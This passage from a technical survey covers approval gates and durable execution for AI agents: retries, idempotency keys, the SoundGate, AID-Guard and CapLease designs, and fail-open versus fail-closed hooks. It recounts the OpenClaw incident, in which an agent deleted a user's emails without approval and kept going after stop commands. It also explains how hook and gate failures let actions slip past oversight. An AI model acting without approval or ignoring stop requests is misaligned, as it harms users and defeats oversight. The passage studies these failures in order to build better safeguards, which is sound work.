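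The Python library tries to cancel the first attempt about five seconds after the deadline, but by then the provider already has the request. Temporal recommends setting a shorter time limit on the call to the provider than on the activity, so that the activity can handle a slow reply before the service starts another attempt. Even then, a timeout doesn't show whether the refund went through.

### Why the refund still needs a key

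Temporal retries a failed activity forever by default. This usually helps, because an hour-long outage at the provider doesn't stop the refund. But if a worker pays the refund and crashes before reporting it, the history contains no result, so the service waits for the deadline and tries again. Temporal's *Activity Definition* describes this problem and gives duplicate charges as an example. Temporal guarantees that the workflow sees an activity complete exactly once, but the activity itself may have run several times.

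Khan's tests don't measure these duplicates because retries were turned off. Marla and Bhatnagar's 168 Temporal histories do include lost confirmations, and each recovery policy led to the same number of double payments on Temporal as on LangGraph.

Changing the engine therefore made no difference to this problem. An idempotency key does, if the provider supports one.

Temporal suggests building the key from the ID of the workflow run and the ID of the activity, which stay the same across retries. But a long workflow may use Continue-As-New, which ends the current run and starts another with an empty history. If that happens while the refund's outcome is unknown, a new attempt would get a different key. It is safer to create the key when the agent proposes the refund and pass it to `send_refund` as an argument. Temporal records the arguments when it schedules an activity and reuses them on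 every attempt, and the workflow can carry the same key into a new run.

Endless retries can also outlast the key. Temporal's Schedule-To-Close Timeout limits the total time for all attempts, so the developer could set it to expire before the provider is allowed to delete the key. When that timeout expires, the workflow should check whether the refund exists or ask a person, because an attempt may have succeeded.

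### Duplicate and late approvals

Signals can occasionally arrive twice. Temporal's *Approval Pattern* warns that duplicates can overwrite earlier decisions, but its basic example stores only the latest signal. Suppose the workers are down over a weekend. The manager approves the refund, then changes the decision to a denial, and a faulty web server later sends the approval again. On Monday the workflow processes all three signals in order, keeps the last one, and pays the refund.

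The numbered answers described earlier prevent this, because the workflow can ignore answer 1 once it has received answer 2. Temporal's *Handling Signals, Queries, & Updates* likewise tells developers to put their own key in each signal and have the workflow check for duplicates.

Temporal also offers a kind of message called an update. The service removes duplicate updates within a run, and the sender can wait for a reply. A manager's screen could therefore show "accepted" or "this request has expired". With a signal, the screen could show only that the service received the message.

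If the manager answers just as the deadline passes, the order of events in the history determines which came first. If the timer came first, the wait ends with a timeout, and a later approval has no effect unless the developer has planned for it.

An approval can also come too early. In Phillip's sample program, the workflow emails the approver, writes an entry in an audit log, clears any stored decision and then waits for an answer. If the approver answers after the email but before the program finishes the audit entry, the program erases the answer and waits for another. This gap is normally short, but it could last more than ten minutes if the audit log is down, because the program tries to write the entry up to ten times. The signal is still in the event history, but the workflow no longer acts on it. Clearing the old decision before sending the email would fix this.

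### When the code changes during the wait

The company may well deploy new code during a three-day wait, but replay works only if the workflow is deterministic, meaning it produces the same commands in the same order every time.

Suppose that on Tuesday a developer adds a fraud check before the email. On Thursday the worker replays Monday's workflow with the new code. The next step in the code is the fraud check, but the history has the email in that position, so the worker reports a determinism error. By default, Temporal keeps retrying the replay instead of failing the workflow, and the approved refund doesn't go out until somebody fixes the code.

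An operator could instead reset the workflow to an earlier point, but Temporal warns that this can throw away model calls the company has already paid for. The model may also have to propose the refund again, perhaps for a different amount.

Some code changes cause no error because, as Temporal explains, replay compares the types and IDs of activities but not their arguments. If Tuesday's new code adds $10 for shipping when it calls `send_refund`, the customer gets $160 on Thursday, although the manager approved $150. `send_refund` should therefore compare the amount with the saved approval before paying.

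Temporal offers two main ways to handle code changes:

- With patching, which Temporal's *Versioning* describes, the workflow contains both the old and the new code. A marker in the history shows which one to use, and the developer removes the old code once no workflow needs it.
- With Worker Versioning, the company keeps old workers running beside the new ones. A pinned workflow finishes on the version it started on, while an auto-upgrade workflow moves to the new version and still needs patches.

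Worker Versioning became generally available in March 2026 (Chavis, 2026, *Announcing GA for Worker Versioning and Public Preview for Upgrade on Continue-as-New*). For agents that run for weeks, Temporal recommends pinning each run to one version and changing version when Continue-As-New starts the next run (*Worker Versioning*).

Pinning suits a pending approval because the refund runs on the code that was in place when the manager received the approval request. But the refund also misses any bug fix or lower refund limit in the new code, so it is safer to keep the limit in a database and read it just before the payment.

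Developers can find determinism errors before deployment by replaying saved histories with the new code, which Temporal calls replay testing. These should include some histories that stop at the approval, since a deployment is likely to interrupt workflows waiting there.

### Other engines

Other workflow engines handle the wait in similar ways:

| Engine | How work continues after a crash | How the approval arrives |
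|---|---|---|
| Azure Durable Functions | Replays an event history | As an external event, which can arrive twice |
| AWS Step Functions | Continues from the recorded step | A program returns a token that the workflow sent out with the request |
| Restate | Reruns the code with saved step results | By completing a "durable promise", a stored placeholder for the answer |
| DBOS | Reruns the code with step results saved in a Postgres database | As a message to the workflow |

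None of them can tell from its own log whether an interrupted refund reached an outside provider. A newer AWS library for durable execution lets developers explicitly choose how to handle an interrupted step. It runs the step again by default, but developers can have it return an error instead. To ensure that the step runs at most once, they must also switch off retries.

Beldi, a research system presented at the OSDI conference in 2020, closes this gap for data in its own database. It writes each change and its log entry in one atomic operation, so a crash can't leave one without the other. When a function runs again, it finds the log entry and skips the change. Beldi would therefore ensure that $150 of store credit is added exactly once in the company's own database, but it can't ensure this for a refund at an outside provider, because the provider's payment isn't part of the atomic operation.

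The same distinction applies to DBOS's *Durable Execution for Building Crashproof AI Agents*, which promises "no duplicate refunds". Its example agent asks a manager to approve large refunds, but once the manager approves one, the code only changes the order's status to "refunded" in a database. A company that adds a real payment still needs a key. The example also records a refund as rejected if the manager never answers. Its approval link works as soon as anything opens it, so an email scanner that checks links for malware could approve a refund.

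### Are checkpoints enough?

The companies behind these engines argue that agent frameworks' checkpoints are too weak. Restate, which sells a hosted version of its engine, published *Agent checkpointing is far from production-grade resiliency* (van Dongen, 2026) on its blog. Van Dongen argues that checkpoints restart work from the last saved boundary, can't restart a dead process by themselves and don't stop two processes from continuing the same run.

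Khan's tests support much of this. After Khan killed a process, LangGraph repeated finished work, and 16 processes produced 16 effects from one approval. Temporal reused its finished work, and its service reassigns unfinished work to another worker without waiting for the application to detect the crash.

But the argument is too broad. LlamaIndex Workflows, Microsoft Agent Framework and the OpenAI Agents SDK also kept finished work when a run resumed after approval, and the paused requests in Khan's crash tests survived without a workflow engine. Van Dongen gives no measurements, even for the claim that checkpoints leave developers with 80% of the hard work.

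Van Dongen also explains that if a worker seems dead but later resumes, Restate's log rejects anything the old worker tries to write, which keeps the records consistent. However, the payment provider doesn't check Restate's log, so the old worker can still send the refund if it can reach the provider.

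## SoundGate: an approval gate outside the agent framework

A company could stop most such workers by making each one ask a separate program for permission just before it calls the payment provider. Khan built SoundGate, a program of this kind, to repair the failures described in *Stop Means Stop*. It runs as its own process, so it doesn't depend on how an agent framework schedules work and, unlike Khan's REMIT, isn't tied to LangGraph.

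To use SoundGate, a developer puts a wrapper around each action tool. The wrapper sends the gate a description of what the tool is about to do and runs the tool only if the gate returns "release". The wrapper takes 22 lines of Python or 42 of JavaScript, and the frameworks' own code stays the same.

### The records and the checks

Each request to the gate contains the ID of the run, a key for the action, and a flag that shows whether the action needs approval. Suppose our refund belongs to run 41 and has the key `refund-7`. SoundGate records which actions it has released, which are pending, which a person has denied, and which runs somebody has cancelled. When a request arrives, the gate goes through these checks and stops at the first that applies:

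1. If the run is cancelled, refuse the action as cancelled.
2. If the gate has already released the action, refuse it as a duplicate.
3. If a person has denied the action, refuse it as denied.
4. If the action needs approval, add it to the pending actions and reply "held".
5. Otherwise, record the action as released and reply "release".

When the manager decides, the gate removes the refund from the pending actions. After an approval, the gate records the refund as released and replies "release", unless somebody has cancelled the run. After a denial, it records the refund as denied. Cancelling a run also removes its pending actions.

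| What happens to the refund | SoundGate's replies | Customer receives |
|---|---|---:|
| The manager approves it | Held, then release | $150 |
| The manager denies it, and the agent submits it again | Held, then refused as denied | $0 |
| The manager approves it, and a restarted node submits it again | Held, release, then refused as a duplicate | $150 |
| A supervisor cancels the run, and a surviving worker submits the refund late | Refused as cancelled | $0 |

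A denial is permanent. In one of Khan's tests, the gate refused a valid approval that arrived after a denial, so a manager who changes their mind needs a new request with a new key.

The cancellation check is an example of fencing, which means blocking late work from a process that the rest of the system treats as stopped. Khan tested it with all six frameworks, and workers that survived a cancellation or timeout could no longer produce an effect. But as with Restate's log, the fence is not at the payment provider, so a worker that freezes after receiving "release" can still send the refund when it resumes, even if a supervisor has since cancelled the run. Khan acknowledges that the gate can't recall an action it has released.

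### Why the key alone is not enough

SoundGate identifies each action by its run and key together. If it used only the key, and two runs both used `refund-7` for different customers, a denial in one run would block the refund in the other. If both refunds were pending, the second would replace the first. Companies could also avoid this by making keys unique across all runs, but every program that creates keys would then have to guarantee that.

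If somebody restarts the whole job as run 42, however, SoundGate treats the refund as a new action and holds it again. A manager who has forgotten the first request could then approve another $150. An action that needs no approval, such as the automatic $20 credit, would go out twice.

The same can happen within a run if the key changes between attempts. A refund with a new key has a new identity, so the customer can be paid twice even though, as Khan correctly argues, mistakes with keys lead to refusals and omissions, never to two releases of one identity. Khan accepts that SoundGate no longer recognises repeats if every attempt has a new key.

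If different actions share a key, SoundGate blocks legitimate work. Suppose a customer returns two items and the developer uses the order number as the key for both refunds. The gate releases the first refund and refuses the second as a duplicate. If the manager denied the first, the gate refuses the second without showing it to anyone.

Khan describes three sources of keys: a name written into the code, a hash of the action's arguments, or a call ID from the framework. A call ID is safe only if the framework keeps the same ID when it repeats a step. The choice of key also affects what an approval covers, because the gate's definition of an action doesn't include the amount. With a fixed name such as `refund-7`, SoundGate can't tell that the agent has changed the refund from $150 to $180 since the manager approved it. With a hash, the changed refund would need a new approval, but so would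 a refund where the model had only reworded a note.

### Released but never sent

SoundGate records a release before the action happens. This order creates a problem if the worker crashes in between:

1. The worker submits the refund, and the gate holds it.
2. The manager approves it.
3. The gate records the refund as released and replies "release".
4. The worker crashes before it calls the payment provider.
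5. A new worker resumes the run and submits the refund again.
6. The gate refuses it as a duplicate.

The customer receives nothing, and every later attempt will get the same refusal. This is an orphaned approval, which can occur because SoundGate provides at-most-once execution. Recording the release only after the payment would instead risk a second refund.

Khan covers part of this case in a proof about the gate's log. If the gate saves a release and crashes before its reply arrives, the worker submits the action again, and the gate refuses it as a duplicate. Khan correctly proves that the action is never released twice, but does not mention that the approved action may never happen at all. Khan's caveat that SoundGate can't guarantee an eventual decision on every held action doesn't cover this refund, which already has one. The reported crash tests could not have exposed the problem because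 they killed the gate, not a worker that had just received a release.

The wrapper can mislead the agent because it reports every refusal as an action that was not performed. If the first worker crashed just after calling the provider, the customer already has the $150, but the agent may tell them that the refund failed or propose another one with a new key.

*ZeroGate* avoids this confusion by keeping the receipt for a permission separate from the evidence of what happened at the destination. SoundGate could similarly divide its released actions into those with a confirmed result and those that still need reconciliation.

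### What survives a restart of the gate

SoundGate can write its releases, denials and cancellations to a log. It saves each entry to disk before replying, and after a restart it reads the log before it accepts any requests. A test log with 1.7 million entries took 1.7 seconds to read. If a crash cut off the last entry, the gate skips it, since nobody can have received a reply that depended on it. If an earlier entry is damaged, the gate does not start until an operator repairs the log.

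The log doesn't include pending actions, so the gate loses them when it restarts. Khan considers this safe because a worker can submit the refund again and the gate will hold it again. But during a three-day wait, the worker may stop running before the manager responds. If the gate restarts on Tuesday and no worker resubmits the refund, there is no pending refund to release when the manager clicks Approve on Thursday. The runtime therefore needs to keep its own list of open requests and resubmit them whenever the gate restarts.

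SoundGate has no built-in deadline for pending actions. Khan wrote a separate program that denies an action when its time runs out, and the program passed all eight checks in a test. However, it records a missing answer as a denial, so a manager who returns from holiday can't approve a request that expired while they were away.

### Leaks, speed and two bugs

Khan sent the actions from the 1,200 live LangGraph runs through SoundGate and denied them. None leaked, compared with 215 without the gate. None leaked in 300 runs with LlamaIndex Workflows or in 300 with the JavaScript version of LangGraph either. In a separate test on Temporal, SoundGate held back an action that ran in parallel with the approval.

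Khan also measured whether SoundGate interfered with approved work. GPT-4o worked on 20 retail tasks from τ-bench, once with the gate and once without it. A program approved every write immediately, and all 20 writes went through. SoundGate added a median of 1.1 milliseconds to each write, while a typical task took about 38 seconds. Eight tasks had different results in the two runs, three of them in SoundGate's favour. Khan attributes these differences to randomness in the models. Twenty tasks are too few to rule out a small effect on how many the agent completes.

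With the log switched on, SoundGate handled 124 requests per second from a single client and 11,984 per second from 128 clients. It reaches the higher rate by saving many requests in one write. Each request waits about 10 milliseconds for the disk, so the figure of 1.1 milliseconds probably comes from a gate that kept its records only in memory. Either delay is negligible for a refund that waits days for a manager's approval.

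Khan also checked the gate's rules with formal verification, which uses mathematical proof or exhaustive search instead of sample tests. A program called a model checker tried every order of requests, decisions and cancellations for a small number of runs and keys, covering about 75 million states in the largest search. A separate proof extended the results to any number of runs and keys. Both were done on a model of SoundGate, so Khan compared the model with the real program over 12 million random operations and found no differences.

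Khan describes two bugs that this work uncovered:

- A worker could submit a pending refund again with the approval flag switched off. The gate released the refund but left it among the pending actions, so a later approval released it a second time.
- A denial that arrived after a release marked the refund as both released and denied.

Random testing found the first bug, and formal verification found the second. (In another passage, Khan names a different pair, one in how the gate handles keys shared between runs and the other in how it discards old records.) Khan fixed both, and a pending action now stays pending whatever flag a later request carries. But the gate still relies on the first request's flag, so a refund that a developer has wrongly marked as needing no approval goes out immediately.

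The proofs cover only what the gate must never do. None of them requires an approved refund to reach the customer, so they could not have detected the orphaned approval.

### Every effect must pass through the gate

SoundGate can stop only actions that pass through it. If a developer forgets to put the wrapper around a tool, that tool still works without going through the gate, and nobody gets a warning. Khan calls the requirement that every action pass through the gate "complete mediation" and describes several ways to enforce it.

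The simplest safeguard against a forgotten wrapper is to add the wrapper at the one place where a framework calls its tools. A checking program can also search the code for calls that bypass the wrapper, though it will miss some. Operating-system rules are stronger, because they can prevent the process that runs the tools from connecting to anything except the gate. A forgotten wrapper then causes an error the first time somebody uses the tool. Other rules can cover actions that don't use the network, such as writing to a shared folder.

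A process restricted in this way also can't reach the payment provider, and SoundGate only returns answers and doesn't send refunds. A company would therefore need another component, with its own access to the provider, to carry out the released actions.

A model may also call tools that don't exist, as Llama 3.3 70B did in 117 of 1,000 runs in one of Khan's experiments. If the runtime passes the unknown names to a general-purpose tool, that tool needs a wrapper too.

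### AID-Guard: one approval, one reservation

Two other designs keep a record of each approval until its outcome is known, which SoundGate does not. Tong, Dai and Guo (2026), in *AID-Guard*, describe a system that treats each approval as a reservation for one effect. The refund would go through these stages:

1. AID-Guard ties the approval to the exact request, including the order and amount.
2. It reserves one use of the approval and issues a single-use permission.
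3. The component that holds the provider's credentials claims the permission with a compare-and-set.
4. Just before sending, this component checks the request again, along with any conditions at the provider that the approval depends on.
5. When the provider confirms the refund, AID-Guard closes the reservation.

If the confirmation doesn't arrive, the reservation stays in use, and nobody can obtain another permission from the same approval. AID-Guard first looks for the result. If the provider recognises repeated requests, AID-Guard can also resend the saved request unchanged. So the approved refund can still go out after a crash that would have orphaned it in SoundGate.

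AID-Guard allows a replacement request only if it has proof that the first request had no effect and the provider guarantees to reject that request if it arrives later. This puts the fence at the provider, where it can also stop a request that has already left the worker. The provider must give the first request a stable identity, offer a way to end it for good, report reliably whether it took effect, and keep that result for long enough. Without this support, AID-Guard leaves the outcome unknown and sends no replacement.

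Tong and colleagues tested this in Stripe's test mode, which moves no real money. In 30 trials, they cancelled a payment, checked that Stripe rejected a late attempt to complete it, and then made one replacement payment. In another 30, they tried to complete and cancel a payment at the same time, and Stripe cancelled it every time. In ten more, they crashed the system after Stripe had cancelled the payment but before AID-Guard had recorded the cancellation. AID-Guard blocked any replacement until it had checked with Stripe. None of these trials produced duplicates, and neither did ten with scheduled emails from the service Resend. None of the trials involved refunds, and a provider may offer no way to cancel a refund already on its way.

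The researchers also tested AID-Guard with parts removed. Without the check just before sending, changed requests went through. Removing the single-use rule or the recovery fence caused no extra effects, because the simulated provider still blocked duplicates itself. The tests therefore give little evidence of how much those two parts add when the provider already recognises duplicates.

Requiring each request to match its approval exactly also blocked a lot of legitimate work. On 48 ordinary tasks, DeepSeek V4 Flash completed 41 without AID-Guard and 20 with it, and Qwen3 Max went from 42 to 25. Of the 38 failures that appeared only with AID-Guard, 33 happened because the model called an approved function with different arguments. In a later run, the researchers let some arguments vary within limits and allowed up to three uses of each approval. DeepSeek then completed 22 tasks, up from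 12 under the strict rules in the same run, and Qwen completed 26, up from 17. Neither version allowed an unsafe effect. Allowing three uses may be fine for looking up an order, but an approval for a refund should work only once.

With AID-Guard, a successful action took a median of 6.8 seconds, compared with 2.9 seconds without it. Recovery after a lost response took about ten seconds on average. Tong and colleagues describe the system as an unoptimised prototype.

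### Beyond Single-Use Tokens: one record per decision

Many systems represent an approval with a single-use token, a code that stops working after one action. *Beyond Single-Use Tokens* (Xu, Fan and colleagues, 2026) shows that an approved action can still run twice. Suppose an agent uses a token to transfer $500, but the confirmation gets lost, so the agent requests the transfer again. If the system records only that the first token was used, it can issue a second one for the same approval, and the agent could send another $500.

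Their system, CapLease, keeps a permanent record of the approval itself:

α = (σ, e, b)

Here σ is the action (including the user, target and all arguments), e is the person's confirmation, and b is the number of times the action may happen. The database allows only one record for each combination of σ and e, so a new token, worker or run doesn't create a new approval. SoundGate, by contrast, treats the same refund in a new run as a new action. If the customer is owed a second $150, the manager confirms again, which creates a new e. A double click or a repeated message must keep the old e, or one decision would count as two.

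Each permitted use starts as "issued". It becomes "prepared" just before the worker calls the provider and "committed" when the provider confirms the result. Only one worker can move it from issued to prepared. That step also creates an idempotency key:

k = hash(record, use number, tool)

If the worker crashes after preparing the refund, a new worker finds it marked as prepared and sends it again with the same k. Xu and colleagues prove that the numbers of issued uses, admitted uses and effects never exceed b:

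effects ≤ admitted uses ≤ issued uses ≤ b

The first inequality holds only if the provider recognises k and ignores repeats.

The researchers tested how often agents ask for the same action again by giving models from three families 282 high-risk actions with unclear outcomes. The models proposed an equivalent action in 39.8% of 10,152 runs. The rate was 58% after a lost confirmation, 46% after a timeout and 24% after a handover or restart. These rates count proposals, not completed duplicates, so they don't contradict Li's finding that frontier models rarely duplicate an action when only the reply is lost. Systems that tracked only tokens issued a new token for all 4,036 repeated proposals, while CapLease issued none.

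A second version kept the same records on a server and gave the worker only a reference to them. It worked equally well, which shows that the protection comes from the permanent record, not the token.

The researchers also killed and restarted the system in 12,000 different ways, at 12 points in the process. No action went over its limit, and duplicate effects appeared only when the receiving service didn't recognise the key. The three steps took an average of 0.92 milliseconds, close to SoundGate's delay, though the tests ran on different systems.

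CapLease has to recognise when two differently worded calls mean the same thing. On 324 pairs of equivalent calls, rules written for each tool reduced missed matches from 13.9% to 0.9%. The rules produced no false matches on another 324 pairs whose calls had different effects. If CapLease missed a match, it would treat the repeated call as a new action needing its own confirmation, and a manager might confirm it without noticing the repeat.

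The three designs behave differently when a worker crashes after getting permission and a new worker takes over. The table applies their rules to our refund, assuming that any key is still valid.

| Provider and time of the crash | SoundGate | AID-Guard | CapLease |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recognises keys; crash before sending | Refuses the retry: $0 | Sends the saved request: $150 | Sends with the same key: $150 |
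| Recognises keys; crash after payment | Refuses the retry: $150 | Recovers the result: $150 | Recovers the result: $150 |
| Ignores keys; crash before sending | Refuses the retry: $0 | Waits for a person: $0 for now | Sends again: $150 |
| Ignores keys; crash after payment | Refuses the retry: $150 | Waits for a person: $150 | Sends again: $300 |

If the provider ignores keys, the new worker can't tell the last two rows apart. CapLease's automatic retry should therefore be off for that provider, and a person should check whether the refund went out.

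## When the gate itself fails: block or allow

SoundGate, AID-Guard and CapLease can control the $150 refund only while they are running. If the gate has crashed or the worker can't reach it, the worker gets no decision. The system must then either block the refund (fail closed) or send it (fail open).

### Kubernetes turns the choice into a setting

Kubernetes is an open-source system that runs programs across many machines. Every change, such as starting another copy of a program, goes through a component called the API server. Companies can add their own checks with admission webhooks, which Kubernetes' *Dynamic Admission Control* defines as HTTP callbacks that receive admission requests. A webhook might reject any program from an unknown publisher. Usually no person is involved, but the API server has to wait for the webhook's answer, much as a refund worker waits for the gate.

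If a webhook gives no usable answer, the API server rejects the change when the webhook's `failurePolicy` is set to `Fail` and allows it when set to `Ignore`. The conference slides *The Wonders and Woes of Webhooks* list `Fail` as the default. An answer that exceeds the time limit also counts as a failure. The default limit is now 10 seconds, compared with 30 for webhooks created the older way, and Kubernetes recommends keeping it short.

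Cisco calls this default a serious problem because a webhook can fail for many reasons, such as a bug, an invalid certificate or a slow response from another service it depends on. The failure may only delay a new release. In more serious cases, a program that was already running has to move to another machine and can't start there.

Blocking can also prevent the repair. iximiuz Labs' *Lesson in Kubelings*, a training exercise, retells an outage described by the company Jetstack:

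1. The API server could not get an answer from a webhook set to `Fail`.
2. It rejected every change that the webhook was supposed to check.
3. Restarting the webhook was one of those changes, so the API server rejected that too.

An exemption can prevent this. The example webhook in the slides skips `kube-system`, the area where Kubernetes keeps its own components. A company would also have to exempt the area where the webhook runs.

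Developers of Kubernetes add-ons disagree about the right setting. KEDA adjusts how many copies of a program are running. According to KEDA's *Admission Webhooks*, version 2.14 uses `Ignore`, so companies can keep making changes while its webhook is down. Portal, a smaller project, uses `Fail`. Portal's *Fail-closed semantics* argues that a broken fail-open check is "silently absent", whereas a broken fail-closed check causes errors that an operator notices within minutes instead of months. With `Fail`, every change depends on the webhook, so Portal requires at least two running copies of it.

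### Coding agents usually let the action through

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, and Cursor both let developers add hooks, which are small programs that run at set points in the agent's work. A hook that runs just before a tool call can deny the call. But if the hook crashes, times out or returns invalid data, both products normally continue as if it had not denied the call.

Anthropic's *Hooks reference* describes several ways in which this can surprise a developer:

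- If the path to the hook's script contains a typing error, the hook never runs and the agent continues.
- A script that ends with exit code 1, the usual signal for failure, doesn't block the call. Only exit code 2 does.
- If the hook is a web service, a "403 Forbidden" reply counts as an error, not a denial. To deny a call, the service has to reply with a success code and put the denial in the body.
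- Most hooks have ten minutes to answer by default. A frozen policy check can therefore hold up a command for ten minutes and then fail to stop it.

In Claude Code, a call that gets past a broken hook still goes through the normal permission rules, so the user may see a prompt. But if an earlier rule allows the command, it runs without a prompt.

Developers can reverse the default for each hook with `onFailure: "block"` in Claude Code or `failClosed: true` in Cursor. Cursor's *Hooks* recommends the Cursor setting for security-critical hooks that check calls to outside tools.

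Reports on Cursor's forum show that the setting helps with only some failures. In *beforeShellExecution hook*, a script tried to deny a code upload, but the upload went ahead because the script's answer was not valid JSON, the format Cursor expects. The person who replied agreed that failing open was "the wrong default" for security hooks. A fail-closed setting should catch this fault.

Blocking actions when a hook fails would not catch the failure in *Hooks not firing. Cannot have guardrails*. Cursor on Windows put an extra invisible character at the start of the hook's input. The script couldn't read the input, and its own error handler returned "allow". Because this was a valid response, Cursor did not detect a failure. A developer who wants a fail-closed gate has to make both the hook and the program that calls it fail closed.

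Blocking caused trouble as well. *Agent Shell hard-locks* reports that Cursor sometimes couldn't start any hooks. Because the user had set one to fail closed, the agent then couldn't run shell commands, often for several minutes. An update can also change whether a gate blocks or allows actions when it fails. According to *Hooks no longer accept null and failed closed*, Cursor used to accept an empty answer from a hook as permission, but by version 3.4.17 it treated an empty answer as invalid and blocked the action.

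Neither setting helps if the hook isn't installed where the agent runs. Cursor doesn't load hooks from a developer's home folder when the agent runs in the cloud, and Anthropic says cloud sessions don't read the settings file on the developer's machine. A developer who tests a gate on a laptop and then moves the job to the cloud may have no gate.

### OpenClaw: a gate made of words

In February 2026, Summer Yue, a director of alignment research at Meta, gave the agent OpenClaw access to her email. Ahmed (2026), in *The world’s largest tech gathering is talking about ‘accountability laundering’*, reports that she had first tried it on a small test inbox. According to Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails*, Yue had asked the agent to suggest which emails to archive or delete, and added "don't action until I tell you to".

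This had worked on the test inbox for weeks. Her real inbox was much larger, and it filled the model's context, the text a model can consider at once. OpenClaw then compressed the earlier conversation to make room, a process called compaction. Yue said her instruction was lost during the compaction, and the agent began deleting emails. She used her phone to tell it to stop, but it continued until she reached the computer it was running on and ended its processes.

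This explanation comes from Yue, and nobody appears to have confirmed it by repeating the test. She had also removed instructions telling the agent to be proactive and thought she might have missed one. OECD's *Meta AI Director's Emails Deleted by Rogue OpenClaw AI Agent* (2026) reports the loss of hundreds of emails, while AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* says only that the agent tried to delete them.

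If Yue is right, the approval rule was only a sentence in the conversation, and there was no gate outside the model to crash. The runtime would have carried out a deletion whether or not she had approved it. Such a rule always fails open, because losing the sentence produces no error that could trigger a fail-closed setting.

Afterwards, the agent told Yue that it had saved the instruction to its memory as a hard rule. That may make the rule harder to lose, but the model still has to read and follow it. A gate in the runtime would have held each deletion even if the model had lost the instruction. Yue's stop commands also failed, which shows the need for a way to stop the agent that doesn't depend on the agent obeying.

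### When an attempt has no result

The same choice arises after a crash, when the records show that a worker may have sent the refund but not whether it arrived. *Call-Level Revision Contracts for LLM-Authored Workflows* (Jiang, Pan and Wu, 2026) describes what happens under each policy. In its system, a language model writes a script that uses paid services, such as image generators. A component called the broker authorises each call, records the attempt before sending the call, and saves the result afterwards.

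If the process crashes in between, the restarted broker finds an attempt without a result. By default it fails closed, so it doesn't repeat a call that has an effect, and the run waits for an operator. The operator can do one of two things:

- **Reconcile the attempt.** The operator finds out what happened and enters the result, and the run continues without another call.
- **Abandon the attempt.** The operator gives up on the old call, and the broker may send it again.

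If k calls were in flight when the crash happened, abandoning them can repeat at most k effects. Suppose four workers were each sending a $150 refund, and two of the refunds had reached the provider. If the operator abandons all four attempts, two customers get their refunds and the other two get paid twice, which costs the company an extra $300. The most it could lose is $600, if all four refunds had reached the provider. If the operator does nothing, nobody gets paid twice, but two customers keep waiting.

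This limit applies to each crash, so three crashes could repeat 3k effects. It also counts effects rather than money, and one repeated $5,000 refund would cost more than thirty of ours.

The limit depends on the attempt records. If the database is down, a fail-open broker sends the refund without first saving a record. After a crash, no record shows that the refund was in flight, so a restarted run could send it again without asking anyone. Jiang and colleagues therefore give no limit for this policy and leave the risk to the operator. Their broker blocks actions when its storage fails, unless an operator explicitly turns that off. If the provider recognises idempotency keys, a repeat does no harm and the choice matters much less.

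### What each choice costs

The main argument for blocking is that a delay is usually easier to repair than a wrong action. A company can pay a late refund tomorrow, but it may never recover money sent to the wrong person. Blocking also takes away an attacker's reason to break the gate, because if the gate allowed actions when it failed, anyone who could overload it could get a fraudulent refund through.

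The main argument for allowing actions when the gate fails is that people approve most requests anyway, so blocking mostly holds up legitimate work. Users also tend to get rid of gates that interrupt them. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that a quarter of interactive sessions start in a mode that bypasses permission prompts. A gate that fails often and blocks every action while it is down could lead more users to choose such a mode.

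A simple calculation shows how the two costs compare. Let p be the share of requests that a person would deny, H the average harm if one of those actions goes ahead, and D the average cost of delaying an action that the person would approve. While the gate is down, the average cost per request is:

cost of allowing = p × H

cost of blocking = (1 − p) × D

Blocking and allowing do equal expected harm when H / D = (1 − p) / p, where H is the harm from a wrong action and D is the harm from a delay. Anthropic found that Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts, so p, the share they reject, is 0.03. The break-even ratio is therefore 0.97 / 0.03, or about 32. Blocking is better if a wrong action does more than 32 times as much harm as a delay, and otherwise allowing is better.

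Suppose 1,000 refund requests of $150 arrive during an outage, and managers would deny 30 of them. Allowing all the requests costs the company $4,500 in wrong refunds, while blocking them delays 970 legitimate refunds. If each delay costs more than about $4.64 in staff time and lost business, blocking costs more than allowing.

The result depends heavily on the approval rate:

| Decision | Share denied | Harm at break-even, as a multiple of delay |
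|---|---:|---:|
| Claude Code permission prompts | 3% | 32 |
| The same prompts, in an earlier Anthropic post | 7% | 13 |
| Plans that Claude Code presents for approval | 39% | 1.6 |

The earlier figure comes from Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. People reject plans much more often than single commands, so a gate for plans should usually block when it fails, even if a wrong plan would do only a little more harm than a delay.

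### What the calculation assumes

The formula treats every denial as correct and every approval as harmless. To test how well people judge these prompts, Anthropic hired 1,053 testers for a coding study and, once in each session, replaced the text of a permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. The testers didn't know what the study was measuring, and approving the prompt never ran the command.

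The testers refused the dangerous command in 143 cases, or 13.6%. The company also tested auto mode, in which a model called a classifier checks each tool call in place of the user. Auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%, including 800 that the testers had approved. The testers refused six that auto mode allowed, and both allowed the remaining 110. In long sessions, the testers' refusal rate fell from about 17% early on to about 5% after at least 50 prompts.

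These figures call for caution because Anthropic makes auto mode and designed the comparison. The testers also had nothing of their own to lose in the test environment, so people may be more careful with their own projects. Every substituted command was dangerous, so the trial did not measure how often auto mode blocks harmless work. In the earlier tests, Anthropic found that the classifier wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary calls and missed 17% of 52 real cases in which the agent had gone too far.

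The trial also shows that users can't be denying only dangerous prompts. Users caught only 13.6% of dangerous commands, so if the 3% of prompts they deny were all dangerous, 22% of all prompts would have to be dangerous (0.03 / 0.136), which is hard to believe. Users probably deny many prompts for milder reasons, such as a command that would work but isn't what they wanted. The average harm H may therefore be much smaller than the harm from a dangerous command.

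Blocking also helps less when the reviewer is bad at spotting dangerous commands. If such a command waits until the gate works again and a tired user then approves it, the company suffers both the delay and the harm.

Other assumptions bias the formula towards allowing too much. An estimate of the average cost can miss rare disasters. If one request in 1,000 would delete a database worth $1 million, that request alone adds $1,000 to the average cost of allowing a request. The formula also assumes that the mix of requests stays the same during an outage, which is wrong if an attacker caused the outage. The 97% comes from programmers approving commands, so a company should use its own approval rate for refunds.

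Finally, D grows as the delay gets longer. A ten-minute delay hardly affects a customer, but a three-day delay may drive the customer away. A company might reasonably block refunds at first and have a person reconsider if the outage lasts all afternoon.

### When blocking does the damage

When an action would stop ongoing harm, delaying it can cost more than taking it by mistake. Suppose a thief takes over a support employee's account and sends a fraudulent $150 refund every six minutes. The agent notices and proposes to suspend the account, but the gate is down for an hour. If the system blocks the suspension, the company loses $1,500. If it allows the suspension and the agent was wrong, an employee can't work for an hour, which costs perhaps $40.

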